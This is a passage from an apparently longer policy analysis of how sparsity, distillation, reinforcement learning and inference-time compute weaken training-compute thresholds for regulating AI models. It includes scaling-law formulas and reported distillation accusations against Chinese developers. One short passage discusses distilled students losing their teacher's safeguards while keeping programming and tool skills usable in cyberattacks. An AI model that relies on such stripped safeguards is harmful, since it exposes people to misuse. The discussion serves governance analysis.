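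Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is larger still. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report, gives 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, with 16 of 896 experts selected for each token. A model with that many active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on 16 trillion tokens. K2 was trained on almost that many, and V4-Pro on twice as many, so K3 is very probably above the threshold.

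| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP | FLOP if the model were dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
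| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 16 trillion would reach the EU threshold | 10^25 at that point | 2.7 × 10^26 at that point |

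Sparsity has not kept these developers permanently under the threshold, because they have used the compute it saves to train larger models on more data. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 took about three times as much pretraining compute as its largest of 2024. All the sparse models in the table with known token counts still used no more than a tenth of California's and New York's threshold of 10^26.

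### Which parameters to count

A model's parameter count can vary greatly depending on which parameters are included. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of open models, the largest of which has 379 billion parameters in total, or 376 billion without its vocabulary tables, of which 23.6 billion are active per token. The tables matter more for the smallest model, which has 1.08 billion parameters with them and 0.88 billion without. Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and the smallest model reaches that figure only if the tables are counted.

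Some models also have large lookup tables. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, plus a table of another 51 billion. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, so the table uses memory but adds almost nothing to the FLOP count. The revoked US executive order applied to models with "at least tens of billions" of parameters, a criterion this model would have met on its total count but not on its active count.

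Developers can also change the total parameter count without changing the active count. A.X K2, a model from a South Korean government programme, has 256 competing experts, up from 192 in the previous version. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the new total as 688 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

The FLOP count is much better defined, because an idle parameter takes part in no operations under any convention. But outsiders need the active parameter count to estimate it, and they may not have that. Before Moonshot published K3's details, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters. The actual figure was 104 billion, so anyone using the estimate would have underestimated K3's training compute by about half.

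### How much compute sparsity saves

Comparing the benchmark scores of finished models can't isolate the effect of sparsity, because developers also change their data and methods between models. Controlled experiments can isolate it, but only on a much smaller scale.

Abnar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained mixture-of-experts models using 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP of training compute. They varied the share of idle experts from 0% to 98%. At every level of compute, the sparser models reached a lower loss, provided the total number of parameters could grow. The best model at 98% sparsity had more total parameters than the best dense model but fewer active ones, so it used less compute per token and could be trained on more tokens with the same total compute.

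The result changes if memory limits the total. For a fixed number of parameters there is a best level of sparsity, and beyond it too few parameters are active. For models with up to about 500 million parameters, that best level was usually zero. To describe these effects, Abnar and colleagues extended the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ)

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and S is the share of idle experts. The first three terms are the familiar ones for the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, the effect of model size and the effect of data. The fourth is the effect of sparsity, and the fifth lets that effect vary with model size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same form to new training runs with sparsities from 50% to 98.1% (under a slightly different definition), and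 again found that more sparsity lowered the achievable loss at all five budgets.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the saving as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. The researchers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The main experiments used compute budgets of 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and 2 to 256 experts. The saving rose as the share of active experts fell, and the lowest share they tried, 0.8%, always gave the lowest loss.

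From these runs, the researchers predicted that a model with about 3% of its experts active would use compute more than seven times as efficiently as a dense model at 10^22 FLOP. They tested the prediction by training one pair of larger models. The sparse model had 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and the dense one had 6.1 billion. Training on the same trillion tokens took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for the sparse model and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense one. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores.

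This pair also shows why neither parameter count is a good proxy for capability. The sparse model performed like a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, but it has almost three times that many parameters in total and about a seventh as many active.

#### Does the saving grow with scale?

According to Abnar and colleagues, Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that sparsity helped less as models grew larger, and Ludziejewski and colleagues attributed this in 2024 partly to the experimental design. The experiments had kept the number of training tokens and the size of the experts constant.

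Whether the saving grows depends on how sparsity changes the scaling curve. Tian and colleagues model loss as αC^(−β), with separate constants for dense and sparse models. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

saving = (α_dense/α_sparse)^(1/β_dense) × C^(β_sparse/β_dense − 1)

If sparsity changes only the constant α, the exponent on C is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If it also makes the curve steeper, the saving grows with C. Tian and colleagues found that the saving does grow, and their published coefficients imply that, for a model like the one they tested, it rises by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^25 FLOP, the formula would give a saving of about fourteenfold, but that amount of compute is more than four orders of magnitude beyond the data used to fit the formula.

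Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity reduced the loss by about the same amount at each compute budget. The amount of compute saved could still grow with the budget, because larger dense models need ever more compute to achieve the same reduction. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, leaves open the possibility that the saving does not grow, and identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law.

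The evidence therefore suggests that the saving at least persists at larger scales and probably grows. Experiments support a factor of seven at around 10^22 FLOP. No published comparison of this kind comes close to 10^25 FLOP, where a dense control model would cost as much as a leading model. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) criticises the small budgets of Abnar and colleagues, but its own largest runs used only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. It does find that a sparse model can beat a dense one with the same total number of parameters and the same training compute, so the advantage does not always require more memory.

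Lower loss may not improve every ability equally. Abnar and colleagues found that models with the same loss scored similarly on most kinds of task whatever their sparsity, but denser models did better on reading comprehension. They suspect that sparse models do worse there because they do less computation per token, and they found that step-by-step reasoning helped sparse models more than dense ones. DeepSeek-V3 only partly fits this pattern. It trailed Llama on RACE, a reading test, but led on DROP, another reading test, by 89.0 to 86.0.

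### Would a lower threshold help?

If sparsity reduces compute by a factor of seven, the obvious response is to divide the threshold by seven. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 1.4 × 10^24, and every sparse model in the table would exceed it.

A small dense model trained on an enormous amount of data can use almost the same training compute as a much stronger sparse model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so a single compute threshold can't distinguish between them. *ÜberWeb* puts the training compute of Qwen3-8B, a small dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

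A lower threshold that applied only to sparse models would not cover Qwen3-8B, which is dense. But the compute saved by sparsity depends on the share of active experts, their size and the training budget, so regulators would have to choose one reduction in the threshold for many designs or estimate a separate one for each. Using total parameters in 6ND would be simpler, but it would count operations that never took place. It would also overstate capability. The sparse model that Tian and colleagues tested would count as almost three times the size of the dense model whose performance it matched.

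Any new threshold would also need regular revision. If the EU had lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP in early 2025, just low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pretrained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would still have fallen below it in 2026. Yet V4-Flash's base model beats that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model of the same size as V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek attributes this to better data and training methods as well as the architecture, so even a perfect correction for sparsity would not have kept the threshold up to date.

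## Distillation: capability drawn from another model's compute

A distilled student model benefits from the computation used to train its teacher, possibly at another company, whereas the developer of a sparse model performs all the computation needed to train it. The student's FLOP count omits most of the teacher's computation. How much this weakens a compute threshold depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires, and on whether training the teacher and student together took less compute than ordinary training would have.

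### Probabilities, answers and synthetic data

In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. In ordinary pretraining, the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. In distillation, it depends on the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss for one token as:

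L = −τ² Σ p_a log q_a, where p_a = exp(z_a/τ) / Σ exp(z_b/τ)

Here z_a is the teacher's logit for token a, p_a is the resulting probability, and q_a is the student's probability, computed in the same way from its own logits. Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A temperature τ above 1 flattens both lists. If a teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at τ = 1, it gives them 0.75 and 0.25 at τ = 2, so the student learns more about the less likely token. A higher temperature also shrinks the updates to the student, and the factor τ² compensates. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1.

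Researchers disagree about why this works. One explanation is that the probabilities the teacher model assigns to wrong answers carry information. After "The capital of Australia is", the training text contains only "Canberra", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana".

Matching probabilities normally requires the teacher's weights, because the developer needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary, that means 128,000 probabilities per token of text. Companies therefore tend to use this method on their own models. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to the research group Epoch AI.

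A developer who can see only the teacher's answers can still train a student on them as ordinary text. The answers may include a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its final answer. This method doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so a paying customer can use it too, although the company that provides the teacher can make it harder by hiding the traces.

Synthetic data is a broader category, meaning any training data a model produces, whether or not the aim is to copy that model's abilities. Moonshot, for example, used models to generate whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, and regards this as an extreme case. A developer can also have a stronger model grade the student's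 attempts during reinforcement learning, so the student learns from the teacher's scores and may never be trained on its text.

Some distillation is accidental. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek pretrained V3 on web pages and e-books without adding synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3's base model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It then tested whether much smaller models could learn the same skills from R1's written answers.

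An intermediate version of R1 generated several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, about 600,000. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, drawn largely from V3's training data. The full set had 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. DeepSeek used it to fine-tune six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It trained them for two or three passes over the data, without reinforcement learning.

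For comparison, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one student, directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, final version | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
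| Intermediate version that wrote the reasoning samples | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same base model, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

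The 32-billion-parameter student beat the directly trained model on all three tests, and by more than 25 points on AIME. It also beat V3, which has about twenty times as many parameters in total.

A lack of compute probably doesn't explain the weaker result of direct reinforcement learning. Each step used 512 answers, so 10,000 steps used about 5 million. If those answers were as long as the distillation samples, generating them and training on them took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly three or four times as much as fine-tuning the student.

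Distillation can work with far less data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning the same base model on R1's solutions to only 920 problems from past AIME competitions, with one solution per problem. After five passes, the student outperformed versions of the base model that other groups had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Assuming 10,000 tokens per solution, the fine-tuning took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B could do that much computation in under two seconds.

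A data set this small can't contain much mathematics. It probably taught the student model to write long solutions, check them and try other approaches, which helped it use what it already knew. In that case, much of the student's ability came from its own pretraining, which its FLOP count includes.

Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning also depends on how well the developer does the reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which another group had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning. DAPO averaged 93.6% on three tests and the student 91.4%. Both scored above 90% on every test, which left little room for a larger difference. But the result suggests that part of the 25-point gap on AIME came from DeepSeek's particular reinforcement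 learning recipe.

### Three accounts for one student

The 32-billion-parameter student learned its new skills from 804,745 samples containing 4.3 billion tokens. It trained on them three times, for a total of 12.9 billion tokens.

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student, three passes | 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (12.9 × 10^9) | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Writing the samples | 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) | 3.2 × 10^20 |
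| Pretraining the teacher | 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Two passes of fine-tuning would take 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The figure for writing the samples is a minimum, because DeepSeek also generated answers that it threw away. The company reports spending 5,000 chip-hours on creating the data. At the speed they reached when pretraining V3, the chips would have performed about 6 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, but the actual number is probably lower because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text.

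Pretraining the teacher took about 1,300 times as much compute as fine-tuning the student. DeepSeek puts the teacher's own post-training at 147,000 chip-hours, about 5.5% of the chip-hours used for pretraining. That total includes an earlier experimental model and the creation of the data. Erben and colleagues had estimated a share of around 20%.

The fine-tuning also used far less compute than the student's original training. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission usually treats a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. Here that limit is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 450 times the compute of the fine-tuning. Even if Alibaba had used only 20 tokens per parameter, the limit would be 4 × 10^22 FLOP, still about 16 times the compute of the fine-tuning.

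The student's cumulative total is therefore about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP with or without distillation. Adding all of the teacher's pretraining compute would bring it to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold of 10^25. The teacher was a sparse model that also stayed below the threshold, so in this case the compute saved by sparsity added to the compute saved by distillation.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

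DeepSeek's students started from finished base models. Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation as a replacement for ordinary pretraining, with students that learned to match a teacher's probabilities from the beginning. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The law they fitted is:

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L_O))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

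L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L_O is the loss the same student would have reached through ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's parameter count, D_S is the number of tokens it learns from, and the other letters are fitted constants. The last factor resembles the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data. The middle factors depend on the teacher's strength, both absolute and relative to the student's. The law predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

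The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a large teacher and a smaller one trained for longer are equally useful if their losses are the same.

Past a certain point, however, a better teacher produces a worse student, because the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A company therefore can't distil the strongest available model into an arbitrarily small one and expect to keep most of the benefit.

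To decide when distillation is worthwhile, Busbridge and colleagues add up its costs. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, they are:

C ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute the teacher uses to calculate probabilities for the student's data, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher on D_T tokens. In the earlier example of a 405-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, training the student on all trillion tokens instead of a tenth of them would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, still about a seventeenth of the compute needed to run the teacher.

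If the teacher already exists and its predictions need no extra compute, distillation produces a lower loss than ordinary pretraining on a modest training budget. Ordinary pretraining catches up given enough compute or data, and the amount needed grows with the size of the student. But when a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, spending the same total compute on ordinary pretraining of the student always gives a lower loss. Distillation can save compute overall when several students share a teacher, or when the teacher also has other uses, such as serving customers.

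These results are compatible with the idea that capability depends on compute. Distillation lets several models benefit from the compute of one training run, and a threshold based only on a student's own training leaves out that shared compute. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that, with a total budget of at least 10^25 FLOP and a student of at least 10 billion parameters, the best plan divides the compute equally among the three terms, so only a third goes to training the student. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the compute used in their experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, advise regulators to allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold from distillation and similar methods.

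### What a student inherits

A student model can score high on some benchmarks without acquiring all of its teacher's abilities. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student came within 1.4 points of the model that generated its reasoning samples, but it was 8.6 points behind on GPQA Diamond. Skill at competition mathematics seems to transfer to a small model more easily than scientific knowledge, perhaps because a small model has less room for facts.

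The gap between student and teacher also appears wider on newer problems. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 but only 54.9% on AIME 2025, a competition held after R1's release. DeepSeek reports a smaller drop for R1 itself, from 79.8% to about 75%. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's second figure covers just 15 problems and different groups ran the tests. Still, it suggests that the AIME 2024 scores overstated how closely the student matched its teacher.

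There is much less evidence on dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek reported the students' results only on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and even a high score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, wouldn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. What a student learns also depends on what the teacher writes. If the teacher refuses to give instructions for making a pathogen, its answers won't pass them on, but they may well pass on general skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks with tools, both of which a model can use in a cyberattack.

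Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer collecting a model's programming answers has little reason to collect its refusals, but Anthropic offered no test results. If Anthropic is right, a student model could be more dangerous to release than its teacher even if it is less capable.

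#### Can the student pass its teacher?

Busbridge and colleagues' formula adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss, so it always gives the student a higher loss than its teacher. But their experiments included teachers smaller than their students, and in some experiments the student finished with the lower loss.

DeepSeek's work on R1 contains another example. After the intermediate version had written the reasoning samples, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it on the full data set. The new version scored 78.1 on AIME 2024, against 74.0 for the intermediate version, and was also slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. This may be because DeepSeek had discarded the wrong answers, so the new model learned from better solutions than its teacher typically produced. Both versions had the same base model, so the experiment doesn't show that a small student can outperform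 a large teacher.

Further training can also improve students after distillation. *Light-R1* reports that training on another 3,000 examples improved every DeepSeek student tested. A version of the 14-billion-parameter student given more training scored 72.3 on AIME 2024, up from 69.7 and almost level with the 32-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its students substantially.

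None of these experiments shows a small distilled model overtaking the strongest models of its time. If a threshold is meant to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, distillation may therefore weaken it only slightly, because the teacher will often be above the threshold even when its students are not. Distillation is a bigger problem for a threshold meant to mark a level of danger. The 32-billion-parameter student scored within seven points of OpenAI's o1 on AIME 2024, and it came out only weeks after the version of o1 that DeepSeek used for comparison. If a dangerous ability transferred equally well, it could reach models far below the threshold almost as quickly.

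### Copying through paid access

In the DeepSeek experiment, one company trained both teacher and student. During 2026, American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling competitors' models through accounts that broke the owners' terms of service. If the accusations are correct, the student's developer paid at most for the teacher's answers, not for its training run.

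Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mainly targeted programming, tool use and reasoning over long tasks. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

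Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and other technical records. It didn't publish the records. It has a commercial interest in the matter, and it supports restrictions on chip exports to China, citing the campaigns as an argument for them. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had replied publicly when its article appeared.

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a technique common across the industry and said the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's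 request for comment.

The reported figures grew in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed distillation among the abuses the company had disrupted since December 2025, and mentioned one case involving its most powerful class of models. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises the accusations, which attribute 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Some companies allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that such purchases are harder to stop than direct copying. China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

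The American government supported the companies. In a joint advisory on distillation that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They described distillation as the core of the six accused companies' strategy. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation.

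Part of the case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both came out after mid-2025, and the original V3 and R1 were already available by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the advisory does not distinguish between versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures also do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation at the end of September.

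Even if all the accusations are true, the copying would add little to the companies' compute totals. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they would contain 17 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2, on all of them once would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If Claude used 10^12 FLOP per token, somewhat more than Llama 3.1 405B, generating the answers would have taken another 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is about 0.2% of the EU threshold. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would come to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

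Copied data therefore supplements a large pretraining run but does not replace it. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 900 times the number in this estimate, and K3 is very probably above the EU threshold on its own compute. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The threshold is more likely to miss a model such as K2, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, if copied answers gave it abilities that would otherwise have needed much more training.

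Ruberry reports that, according to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, one of the accused companies, rivals Claude Mythos at hacking. The American agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. No published experiment shows that distillation gave GLM-5.3 its hacking ability. To show that, someone would have to train the same model without the copied data and compare the results.

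## Reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 give better answers because their developers train them further with reinforcement learning and because the models write out long reasoning before each answer. Most legal counts of training compute include reinforcement learning, but none include the reasoning a model writes for a user, which is inference.

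### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token than pretraining, because the model has to write each attempt before learning from it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for writing each token, and optionally another 2 for running a reference copy of the model, which developers use to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one. Updating the model takes another 6, the same as in pretraining, for a total of 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

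The first reasoning models improved greatly with a small amount of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of MATH. Its reasoning model o1-high, which Epoch AI believes was built on GPT-4o, scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from V3's base by reinforcement learning alone, went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 in 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, although DeepSeek's own chip-hour figures for all of R1's post-training come to only 5.5% of V3's pretraining.

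Using 20% more compute for pretraining would have achieved far less. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as in the 2020 scaling law, that increase lowers loss by about 0.9%.

These jumps overstate the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because o1-high and R1-Zero also wrote much longer answers than the models they started from, so part of the gain came from extra compute at inference.

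The yield from reinforcement learning may also fall. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, even for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, while pretraining supplies a correct next token at every position. As problems get harder and attempts get longer, each bit takes more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which reportedly took about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, some 10^26 FLOP, and did not seem to improve much as a result. Ord calls this evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI replied that data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3. It added that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could not have done before with any amount of inference.

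#### Its share of training compute in 2026

In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. That pace could not last. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, a single tenfold increase nearly closes the gap, and after that it can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget.

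Evidence on what has happened since is patchy. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that the leading companies are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning and that it has produced the major recent gains. The consultancy Digital Applied reports in *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) that Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. Digital Applied extends this to the leading companies in general, but a specialised programming model is weak evidence about them. For Anthropic, only an upper limit on total training compute is available. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong relays the company's clarification that most of its recent frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning.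 Reinforcement learning's share of training compute therefore ranges from a few per cent for R1 in early 2025 to more than half for Composer 1.5, and outsiders can't assume one figure for all models.

Theory doesn't settle how much of the training compute should go to reinforcement learning either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted scaling laws to small models, some with only 20 million parameters, and compared about 400 ways of dividing each compute budget. Extra pretraining helped more than extra reinforcement learning when the budget was small, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining keeps the largest share.

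A plain sum of training compute is a problem for a threshold because it counts every operation equally. A regulator using it would see no difference between two models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, even if one developer had used a third of that compute for reinforcement learning and the other none.

Some reinforcement learning compute may also be left out of the EU total. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialists for mathematics, programming, tool use and following instructions, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into a single model. If the specialists count as parent models, the compute for their reinforcement learning is excluded, but the Commission's guidelines are unclear about companies that distil their own models. V4-Pro's pretraining came within 3% of the EU threshold, so counting or excluding this compute could decide whether the presumption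 applies to it.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents

A trained model can use more computation on a question in several ways. The simplest is to write more before answering, which gives the model room to try an approach, check it and start again. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, an answer of 100,000 tokens from a model with 37 billion active parameters takes:

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^5 = 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP

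The formula omits the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which becomes significant at this length. Even so, 10^25 FLOP would be enough for more than a billion such answers.

Another way is to attempt the same problem many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

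P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% success rate and 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If each attempt is 100,000 tokens long, all 50 take 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP. With a 0.1% success rate, a model needs about 2,560 attempts to reach the same 92%. Those attempts take 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/500,000 of the EU threshold.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. A model that averages 5% across a set of tasks may always solve one task in twenty and never solve the others, in which case repeated attempts don't help. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, because picking one of the 50 at random still gives only a 5% chance of success. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in twenty, it will accept 5% of all attempts correctly and 4.75% wrongly. An accepted answer is then correct only about half the time, however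 many attempts the user makes.

In a team of agents, one copy of a model divides a job into parts, other copies work on the parts in parallel, and still others may check the results. Unlike copies making independent attempts, these copies can build on one another's findings. The compute is calculated in the same way, so 100 copies of the same model that each process a million tokens use at most 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

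All of these methods need scaffolding, the software around a model that runs its commands, stores its notes and decides when to call it again. Scaffolding can raise performance even without a larger budget. Epoch AI found that o3 did much better with tools than without them. It also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as a product that gets much of its ability from how Anthropic connected the model to other software. Tools can also check a model's work, since running a program the model has written shows immediately whether the program works.

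### Ord's argument

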